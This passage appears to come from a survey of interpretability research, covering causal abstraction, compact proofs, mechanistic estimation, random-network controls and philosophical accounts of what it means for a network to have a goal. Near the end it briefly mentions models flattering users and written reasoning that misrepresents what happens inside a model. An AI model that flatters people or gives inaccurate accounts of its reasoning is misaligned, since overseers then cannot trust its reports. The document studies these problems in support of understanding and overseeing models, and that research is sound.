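Méloux and colleagues assigned variables only to plain groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction forbids more complicated transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible transformation of each layer is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

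1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would lead to it.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network, so that its steps can be matched to neurons in the right order with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

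The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can determine the input from the pattern and output the value that the algorithm's variable would have. When a researcher replaces that value with another, the map has to turn the altered list back into activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead to the answer the algorithm would now give, and the map outputs those. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's steps even if the network never does.

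This is Chalmers's list-keeping machine again, with each layer's activations serving as the list of inputs. Requiring separate parts does not rule it out, because an unrestricted map can use the whole layer to determine the value of each variable, which is what Chalmers warned about.

A smaller example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how a map can cheat. Write +1 for "same" or "yes" and −1 for "different" or "no", so that the two-step algorithm's answer is *B*₁ × *B*₂. Now take a network that works out the whole answer in a single step and holds it in a unit *V*. Another unit, *U*, records whether the first pair matches, but no later part of the network reads it. Define the map as

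*B*₁ = *U*, *B*₂ = *U* × *V*

This gives the right values for every input, because *U* × *V* = *B*₁ × *B*₁ × *B*₂ = *B*₂. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so that *U* = +1 and *V* = −1. A researcher who swaps *B*₁ to −1 while holding *B*₂ at −1 has to set *V* to +1, and the network answers "yes", as the algorithm does. The network and the algorithm agree on every swap, so the accuracy is 100%. But the answer changed only because the map required the researcher to overwrite *V*, the unit that holds the finished answer. Changing *U* by itself has no effect on the answer.

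The example also shows that a perfect score need not place a variable in a specific part of the network, since no single unit holds *B*₂. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions even if that agreement doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using the naming task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. Their most flexible maps were small neural networks that could be run backwards. Pythia language models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights, reached 100% accuracy with these maps while their weights were still random. A model with random weights cannot do the task, so the problem arises even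 in cases the theorem does not cover.

However, perfect maps are not always easy to find. On hierarchical equality, the best map for a random network reached a little over 80% accuracy. Another candidate algorithm for the same task copies the first picture and does everything else in one step. With this algorithm, every type of map stayed near 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, even in a trained network. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough to express it.

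Restricting the maps to linear ones, such as rotations, prevents the trick, because a linear map can only add up weighted activations and cannot form the required product *U* × *V*. Linear maps gave much more believable results in the experiments. For the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100% throughout.

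The restriction to linear maps assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store the relevant information in a form that linear maps can separate. If a network stores a variable in some other form, a linear search will fail, and the researcher will not know whether the algorithm is absent or present in a form the search cannot find. On hierarchical equality, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which suggested that the two relations were no longer available there. Flexible maps did almost perfectly in all three layers. The scores alone cannot show whether the information was still there in a more complicated form or the maps were supplying it.

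Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Allowing loose maps makes the claim empty, but allowing only strict ones may miss real structure, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between. Some networks do break the linear assumption. In small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, researchers found that the direction of a pattern of activations gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, so the assumption is a reasonable starting point there, though nobody has proved it.

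Using linear maps does not make explanations unique either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings without using any rotations. Sun and Toneva, who define a network's representations using linear maps of limited size, also note that more than one alignment map can connect the same network and algorithm.

### What a good explanation adds

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some permitted transformation of its activations. If every transformation is permitted, the definition becomes very easy to satisfy, and they are willing to leave it that way. Even a contrived map gives real control, because anyone who has it can make the network respond as the algorithm would to any swap. Woodward asks only that an explanation give correct answers about what would have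 happened under interventions, and someone who asks no more than that has little reason to object.

They argue that a contrived map does not provide a good explanation. It would work very well for explaining only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment. But researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs, and they may also want to know how it will change with further training. The task itself is usually open-ended, so no list of examples defines it completely.

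Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child uses the two-step algorithm, they should succeed with arrows straight away, because only the pictures fed into *B*₂ have changed. If they fail, *B*₂ stood at best for "same expression" rather than sameness in general. A map that depends on looking up particular inputs supports no such prediction, because it has no entry for arrows until someone who already knows the right answer adds one.

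Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The map had learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. Sutter and colleagues also say generalisation should play a crucial part in judging whether a map reveals anything about a network.

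The reply does not refute the theorem, because the theorem guarantees a map that works on every possible input, including any that a researcher holds back for testing. The failed transfer suggests that such a map is hard to find from a limited sample. That may be enough in practice, since researchers always fit their maps to a sample. If a map fitted to a few thousand inputs still works on quite different ones, the most likely reason is that it captures something the network itself uses.

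The test has to be applied to the map as well as the algorithm, though. All correct algorithms for hierarchical equality give the same answers, so a network's correct answers on new inputs are not evidence for the two-step algorithm over a one-step rival. Successful swaps on new inputs can be evidence, and so can mistakes. Suppose the network misclassifies one mismatched pair as a match. If it uses the two-step algorithm, it should give the wrong answer whenever that pair appears, whatever the other pair is. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern of errors from a network that works out everything in one step.

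Mistakes also raise a question about accuracy that Geiger, Harding and Icard leave partly open. Adding the misread pair to the algorithm as a special exception would make the algorithm match the network perfectly. But the network's response to that pair would then no longer count as an error, because treating the pair as a match would now be what *B*₁ is for. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. On that view, saying that a network represents sameness may require preferring the simpler algorithm, even though it fits slightly less well.

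The reply helps least with the XOR network. Apart from small amounts of noise, the network has only four possible inputs, and all the surviving explanations already fit them, so there is nothing new to predict. Retraining the network on a related task might separate the explanations. If a neuron is an OR gate in one explanation and plays no part in another, the two could lead to different expectations about the effects of retraining. Méloux and colleagues did not try this, and deriving the expectations would require a theory of how training changes networks as well as a description of the algorithm.

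Further training may be a harder test than new inputs. A map built by looking up activations depends on the exact weights, so nothing ensures that it still works when they change. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that predicting how a system will learn requires knowing more than which algorithms it implements. They expect the right limits on maps to vary between kinds of system and kinds of task, but they do not say what those limits are. Until someone does, the claim that a network runs an algorithm is incomplete unless it states what kind of map the researcher allowed, which inputs the map was fitted to, and how well it did on others.

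## Tests that a mere reproduction would fail

Running a copy of a network shows what the network does on one input at a time. An explanation should also reduce the computation needed to establish something about all inputs, and it should help people predict the network's behaviour, including its mistakes on unfamiliar material. A method for finding explanations should find none in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have turned these requirements into tests, but it is possible to pass each test without understanding the network.

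### Proving something about every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run each network on all of them. This proves the network's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the networks, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the networks' mechanism to find short calculations that prove a high minimum accuracy.

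All the networks work in much the same way. Each has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number and copies whatever it attends to. Given a 50 and three 40s, the head gives the 50 about 230,000 times as much attention as each 40, so the network outputs 50.

One proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. If neither a 10 nor a 20 by itself can make the network miss a 50, a mixture of the two can't either. The computer can therefore check simpler inputs, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30), in place of (10, 20, 50, 30), and each simpler input covers many others. A shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the most harmful one is present.

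| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Other short proofs treat attention as following a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more of it, and assume that whatever the pattern leaves out does as much harm as possible. Among these proofs, when the length was the same, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention was closer to the pattern, so a more faithful explanation gives a better proof.

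Assuming the worst becomes a serious problem when errors combine. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and each of ten unexplained parts can shift the score by 1 point in either direction. If the shifts are random, they typically add up to about 3 points and the answer stands, but a proof has to allow for all ten going the same way, a shift of 10 points. In one attempt on the real networks, assuming the worst increased the possible error by orders of magnitude and made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a researcher could understand every pattern in a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

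A short proof can also require little understanding. Checking only the simpler inputs cut the work by a factor of about four million, a step that follows mostly from the layout of a transformer. Using more detailed knowledge of what the networks had learned cut the work only another sixteenfold and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. Someone could therefore prove 95% accuracy without knowing how the networks find the largest number.

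### Estimating instead of proving

An estimate can be much more precise than a proven bound, since errors usually cancel to some extent. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, now studies such estimates, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for them. Its motivating example is a detector that counts an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Anyone running the system on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a catastrophe. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in all, and multiply the results.

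The standard compares an explanation with simply running the network. Let *m*(*c*) be the network's average output in a context *c*, which fixes part of the input, and let *v*(*c*) be the variance of the output there. An estimator *G* receives the weights θ, an explanation π and the context, and may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network would. The centre conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, with which

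average over *c* of [*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *m*(*c*)]² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of *v*(*c*)

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has to be at least as accurate as an average over 10,000 runs in the same time.

The contexts prevent cheating. If the task were to estimate a single average, the explanation could contain the number and *G* could output it, but an explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for a vast number of contexts. The centre also requires *G* to be "mechanistic". It does not define this formally, but roughly, *G* must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. This sample is evidence that it always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimator without an explanation of the pattern would draw no conclusion about the other inputs.

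The best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimated the average outputs of such networks without running them. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how the means, variances and more complicated correlations of the activations change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases it also estimated the probability of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%.

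The method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and the estimator would then need extra information about which ones to track. The centre had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always matches sampling, and also that one always beats it by a definite margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe several problems where the stronger conjecture holds, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The conjecture about matching sampling remains open.

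A contest showed that a method can beat random sampling without learning anything about the particular network. The centre and AIcrowd, a platform for such contests, invited entrants to estimate the average activations of random networks with limited computation, by any method. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran every network on the same evenly spread set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with the help of a language model, reports that one new mechanistic method still had about eight times the error of an evenly spread set of this kind.

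The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore matter more for this question than the leaderboard. The Center offers a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding, and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code. Judges award that prize at their discretion, because a good estimate reflects an understanding of the network only if it is "mechanistic", and nobody has yet defined that word.

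### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A copy of a network reproduces the network's answer to any question, but does not show whether that answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined whether knowledge of the network's mechanism can help to predict this. They gave the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks: the naming task that Wang and colleagues studied, deciding whether a price lies between two others, two tests of knowledge, and a test of following instructions. They changed each task in two ways that should make no difference, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs. The changes caused extra mistakes. For example, rewording the sentences in the naming task cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

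Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions. For the naming task, they first located the activations that record whether the answer is the first or the second name. To judge the model's answer to a new sentence, they then:

1. recorded these activations while the model read the new sentence;
2. took a familiar sentence with other names, which the model had answered correctly, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones;
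3. checked whether the model chose the name in the same position as in its answer to the new sentence;
4. repeated this with other familiar sentences and counted how often the swap worked.

The more often it worked, the more likely they judged the new answer to be right. They assumed that a correct answer to an unfamiliar sentence probably comes from the same mechanism as correct answers to familiar ones.

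Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that need no knowledge of the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other is a *probe*, a simple classifier they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores in the table below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the confidence method, the table shows the best version they tried.

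| Change to the task | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Different worked examples in a knowledge test | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Distracting text in a multiple-choice test | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. The price task shows that familiar inputs can be misleading. With dollar signs, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but with lira signs the probe fell to 0.63. Many internal features accompany right answers on familiar inputs, but few still do off-distribution. Those that did were mostly features that help produce the answer.

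This test can also separate explanations that pass interchange interventions equally well. Some activations in early layers passed nearly every swap but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. An explanation can therefore score almost perfectly on swaps and identify a real step in the computation, but be of little help in finding where the model goes wrong.

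The method is weaker when researchers know less about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from the multiple-choice test, which covers subjects from law to algebra, it was slightly worse at predicting wrong answers than the model's own confidence. The questions have little in common except their format, so researchers had only a very incomplete algorithm to check. The method also predicts only that an answer will be wrong, not what the wrong answer will be.

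A researcher could pass this test with a mistaken description. In a sentence with two names, the position of the repeated name determines the position of the other one. Someone who thought the activations recorded the repeated name's position, when they recorded the other's, would make the same predictions. A researcher could even do well without describing a mechanism. If a model mostly fails on badly garbled sentences, a program that measures how garbled a sentence is will predict many of the model's mistakes.

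### Finding nothing where there is nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for making so many comparisons that some would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar weakness in research on neural networks, where many popular methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The flexible alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments are one example.

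The paper separates four things that can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the explanation would change with another random seed or another sample of data, or one of many comparisons succeeded by luck.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch*: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept from the activations and concluding that the network uses it.

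The proposed control is to apply the same method to *B* randomised versions of the network and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes little computation for most methods, because the randomised networks don't have to be trained.

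Comparing a network with randomised versions of itself changes the meaning of some familiar results. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised versions of BERT. The randomised layers probably still carry some information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from that.

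Another experiment tested whether Pythia-160m represents geography by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The model's vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model therefore adds some geographical structure, but much less than it would seem to from a comparison with guessing.

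Passing the control only rules out explanations that a random network would support equally well. Suppose a trained network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is on. A researcher finds that *A* alone reproduces every output and reports that the network works through *A*. The finding passes the control because a random network would rarely contain such a simple circuit. But the report is incomplete, because *B* alone also reproduces every output.

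To deal with this, the paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model that answers *queries* about the network. A query can ask for the output on some input, or for the output after an intervention. Researchers have to declare three things: how often each query counts (μ), which explanations are admissible (*E*), and how to measure errors (*D*). The quality of an explanation *e* is its average error,

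*L*(*e*) = average over queries *q* drawn from μ of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer to *q* according to *e*)

The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest *L*. In the example, the admissible explanations are the possible circuits, with every unit outside the circuit set to 0:

| Circuit | Ordinary runs | *A* forced on | *B* forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | Wrong when *X* = 1 | Always wrong | Always wrong |
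| *A* only | Right | Right | Wrong when *X* = 0 |
| *B* only | Right | Wrong when *X* = 0 | Right |
| Both units | Right | Right | Right |

If the queries cover only ordinary runs, three circuits are perfect and the task is not identifiable. Adding the two interventions leaves only the circuit with both units. In general, when at least one explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. A researcher who cannot add queries should report all the remaining explanations, not just the one the method happened to return.

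This example is easy because it is obvious which units to force on. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it. Many mappings fit Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks perfectly, even under interchange interventions.

### Asking people to predict

A computer can run all these tests, and can pass them with an explanation that no person could follow. To find out whether people understand a network, researchers can ask them to predict its outputs. In a fair experiment, researchers show two groups the same examples of inputs and outputs, give only one group the explanation, and then ask both to predict the outputs on new inputs. If the groups have equal time and the explanation helps, the group that has it should do better. Researchers can also ask how an output would change if part of the input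 changed, which is harder to predict and closer to the what-if questions in Woodward's account.

Some research teams have used their own explanations to make successful predictions. Gao and colleagues predicted from the bracket circuit that their model would fail on long nested lists, and Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the second name would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes. These predictions are impressive because someone who knew only the task would not expect such errors. But neither team compared its predictions with those of people who had used the model without seeing the circuit.

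Participants' scores depend on which inputs are tested. If a network is right 95% of the time, participants who give the right answers will predict its output correctly 95% of the time, with or without an explanation. If the network gets half of the test inputs wrong, the same strategy scores 50%. Explanations can also give the answer away. A list of the words that made a classifier label a review "negative" often reveals the label, so participants should not see explanations of the inputs they are tested on.

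A true explanation can fail this test because it is too complicated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and recommends considering that limit when deciding which explanations are admissible. The Alignment Research Center instead accepts that a full explanation of a network could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, and wants an algorithm to read it. The two aims are compatible, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. For example, an algorithm might correctly estimate a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster without giving anyone an idea of what the disaster would be.

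### The true algorithm or a useful answer

The tests' significance depends on what an explanation is for. Realists think that a network runs a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it, so they value the tests as signs of having found it. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation give good answers to stated questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatists' side and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation is best is an objective matter.

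If the queries about the clock-face network concern only its outputs, the add-and-subtract rule is the better explanation, because it answers them all correctly and is simpler than the wave method. If the queries also include changes to activations, the rule fails and the wave method is better. A pragmatist accepts each verdict for its own purpose. A realist can reply that the second set of queries reveals what the network is really doing, and the paper concedes that nothing in its framework rules this out. It adds that realists need identifiability too, since evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which is the true one.

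Pragmatists have their own difficulty, because people often do not know in advance what they will need to ask. If someone declares queries about prices in dollars, the resulting explanation may be useless for prices in lira. Researchers can also choose the queries that make a favourite explanation look best. The framework does not prevent this, but it requires them to report their choice so that others can object. The realist ideal is attractive because a true account of the mechanism should also help with questions nobody thought to declare.

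When the evidence fits several explanations, scientists usually prefer the one with certain good qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call these qualities *explanatory virtues* and regard them as reliable signs of truth. They were responding partly to a case in which two teams explained the same model in ways that could not both be right. Among the virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that was not available when someone made the explanation) and being *hard to vary*. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

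log P(data given *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures how complicated the explanation is. Take the network from the previous section that misreads one mismatched pair as a match. Suppose that adding this pair to the algorithm as an exception makes the description 15 bits longer. If the exception improves the fit by only 5 bits, the total falls by 10 and the algorithm is better without it. If the pair turns up so often that the fit improves by 30 bits, the total rises by 15, so the original algorithm was not hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge compact proofs to be a promising method because they take many of the virtues into account.

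Choosing an explanation by virtues such as simplicity can fail, as it does for the network with two copies of its input. On ordinary runs, the circuits with one unit fit as well as the circuit with both and are simpler, so choosing the simplest gives an incomplete account. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer *A* to *B*, because they are exact counterparts. Forcing a unit on shows which circuit is correct. Virtues are therefore most useful for deciding which explanation to test next, and for choosing among explanations that no feasible test would separate.

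A similar disagreement about research strategy intensified in 2025, when researchers debated "pragmatic" and "ambitious" visions of mechanistic interpretability. Proponents of the pragmatic vision judge methods by whether they help with concrete tasks, while proponents of the ambitious one aim to understand thoroughly how networks work. Usefulness is a good test of a tool, but a method can appear useful by luck or because the task is easy, so pragmatic results need random controls and estimates of uncertainty as much as other results do.

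The main difficulty for the ambitious programme is that it has fully explained so little. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that the Alignment Research Center considers more or less fully understood has 32. Its researchers also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed. Hilton argues that ambitious researchers have spent too much time partly understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

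Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem by running it, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director says that such facts very likely have explanations, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. The director gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. For now, claims to understand models of that size can only be answers to particular questions, and the evidence covers only the questions researchers have tested.

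## What it means for a network to have a goal

People especially want to know what a powerful model is trying to achieve, and a list of the concepts active inside it does not tell them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) points out that a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, because a network can represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. A claim about a goal must specify both the proposition and the system's attitude to it, and philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to have such an attitude.

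### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties goals to successful prediction. Someone could predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts, or ignore the parts and assume that it will ring at the time set. Dennett's *intentional stance* is a third method, which treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor:

1. works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn;
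2. works out what it ought to want, which for people starts with things like food and survival and extends to whatever they think is the best means to them;
3. predicts that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

Someone predicting a system's behaviour starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and relaxes that assumption as needed. For Dennett, a system has a goal if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour attributes that goal to it, and nothing more is required.

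This seems to count too many things as having goals, since a lectern behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replies that the desire adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Knowing that a chess opponent wants to win does help predict their moves, because a typical position allows many legal moves but only about half a dozen sensible ones.

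Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps people have goals only relative to less able observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares, without seeing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

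*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea more precise by defining a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list. Listing every dot in a 900-dot grid of black and white bars takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, someone can instead describe the bars with a short rule and add about 90 bits to locate the exceptions, roughly 10 for each. Goals can shorten a description far more. Dennett imagines a chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by one simple rule. Calculating the computer's next move from the cells would mean following trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who treats the computer as a player trying to win only has to find a good move.

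Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person might predict about equally well in the long run, yet give different predictions even about whether that person will commit suicide. Supporters of each interpretation would attribute its failures to noise, and no deeper fact would show which one described the person's real desires. This is troubling for anyone studying a network, because they may want to predict just such rare and serious actions.

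### Goals as internal states

On the representational view, a system has a goal only if an internal state represents the outcome and guides the system's actions towards it. Jerry Fodor held a strong version, in which beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Dennett treats this as a separate empirical hypothesis. The main argument for the hypothesis is that a finite brain copes with an enormous variety of situations, which seems to require representations it can reuse and recombine. Dennett thought in 1981 that some version would prove correct, but denied that any had to. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and behaviour might likewise serve a goal that the system does not represent.

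Millhouse (2021) proposes a test between these positions, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to compute the interpretation. The test would count against the contrived alignment maps that can match any algorithm to any network.

If goals are internal states, researchers should in principle be able to read them from the network. Chalmers calls the ideal version of this *thought logging*. A separate program would take a network's weights and activations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the network's attitudes over time. For a chess player, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, a goal of making that move, and then the move. Chalmers also suggests *reason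 logging*, which would link each entry to the earlier entries that helped produce it. He uses "goal" in a broad sense that does not require a mind.

Attributing beliefs or goals to a network requires a rule for deciding what its internal states represent. Chalmers describes two main kinds: *information* principles, which interpret a state by what it correlates with, and *use* principles, which interpret it by what it leads the system to do. Information principles work well for simple beliefs about the world. For example, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black tiles, and could check the results against the board. Nobody has a comparable way to check for goals. To train a probe for the goal of winning, a researcher would need examples of networks already known to have or lack that goal.

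Roughly, a system desires *p* if it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. So someone who misjudges the system's beliefs will also misjudge its goal. For example, a person who drinks from a glass of poison may want to die, or may think the glass holds water.

Other current methods also identify goals poorly. A feature that activates when a model flatters its user may represent either a tendency to flatter or an explicit aim of flattering. A model can state its goals in its written reasoning, but that reasoning is often an inaccurate and incomplete record of what happens inside the model. A log of activations could miss a goal that is stored in the weights but inactive when the log was recorded.

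### A thermostat, a lookup table and a clone

Dennett counts a thermostat as a very simple case of a system with goals, since treating it as wanting the room at 20 degrees predicts what it will do. But little in the thermostat ties this goal to heat, since the same mechanism connected to a float could control the water level in a tank. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, that a goal is worth attributing when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. The goal of finding food, for example, unifies the many ways an animal searches in response to different signals. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

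On the representational view, whether a thermostat has a goal depends on how it is built. One with a dial has a part that holds the target temperature, and turning the dial from 20 to 15 changes how it responds to every temperature in between. A cheaper model might have a metal strip that always closes the switch below 20 degrees, with no separate part for the target. The two behave identically while the dial stays at 20, but only the first has anything like a representation of a goal.

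The views differ more sharply on a chess program and an imaginary lookup table, like Block's, that lists the program's move for every position. Under Dennett's definition, taken literally, the table wants to win as much as the program does. Suppose the program scores the positions it could reach and moves to the one with the highest score. Reversing the sign of the score would make the program play to lose in every position. No part of the table represents winning, so making the same change there would require rewriting it row by row.

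On Dennett's view, a behavioural clone with all the target network's dispositions, including those on untried inputs, has the same goals, though its maker may have no idea what they are. On the representational view, the clone may lack those goals. Even an exact copy of the weights may not determine what the goals are about, because that can depend on what the system is connected to, as it does for a thermostat mechanism attached to a float.

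### An agent that always picks A

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour leaves its goals open. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The observer knows only the resulting policy π, meaning what the agent does in every situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

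*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose an agent always picks A over B. At least three pairs fit:

| Account | Score for A | Score for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest score |
| Wants B and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest score |
| Wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the scores |

All three predict A every time. Any reward function fits any policy, given a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching the agent in more situations does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what it does in every situation.

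The difference matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants. A helper who hands over A does exactly the wrong thing if the agent wants B. Tossing a coin to decide between A and B limits the expected loss to half the loss from choosing wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

Preferring the simplest account does not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's whole policy has 1,000 bits. A few extra instructions turn it into any of three accounts:

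- The agent has no desires and simply follows the policy.
- The agent wants to do whatever the policy says, and picks what it wants most.
- The agent wants to avoid whatever the policy says, and picks what it wants least.

If the additions take 20 to 40 bits, each account is at most 1,040 bits long. No other account can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because a planner and a reward function together generate the policy, and the policy's shortest description is 1,000 bits. All three accounts are therefore close to the minimum length, and the small differences between them depend on the programming language.

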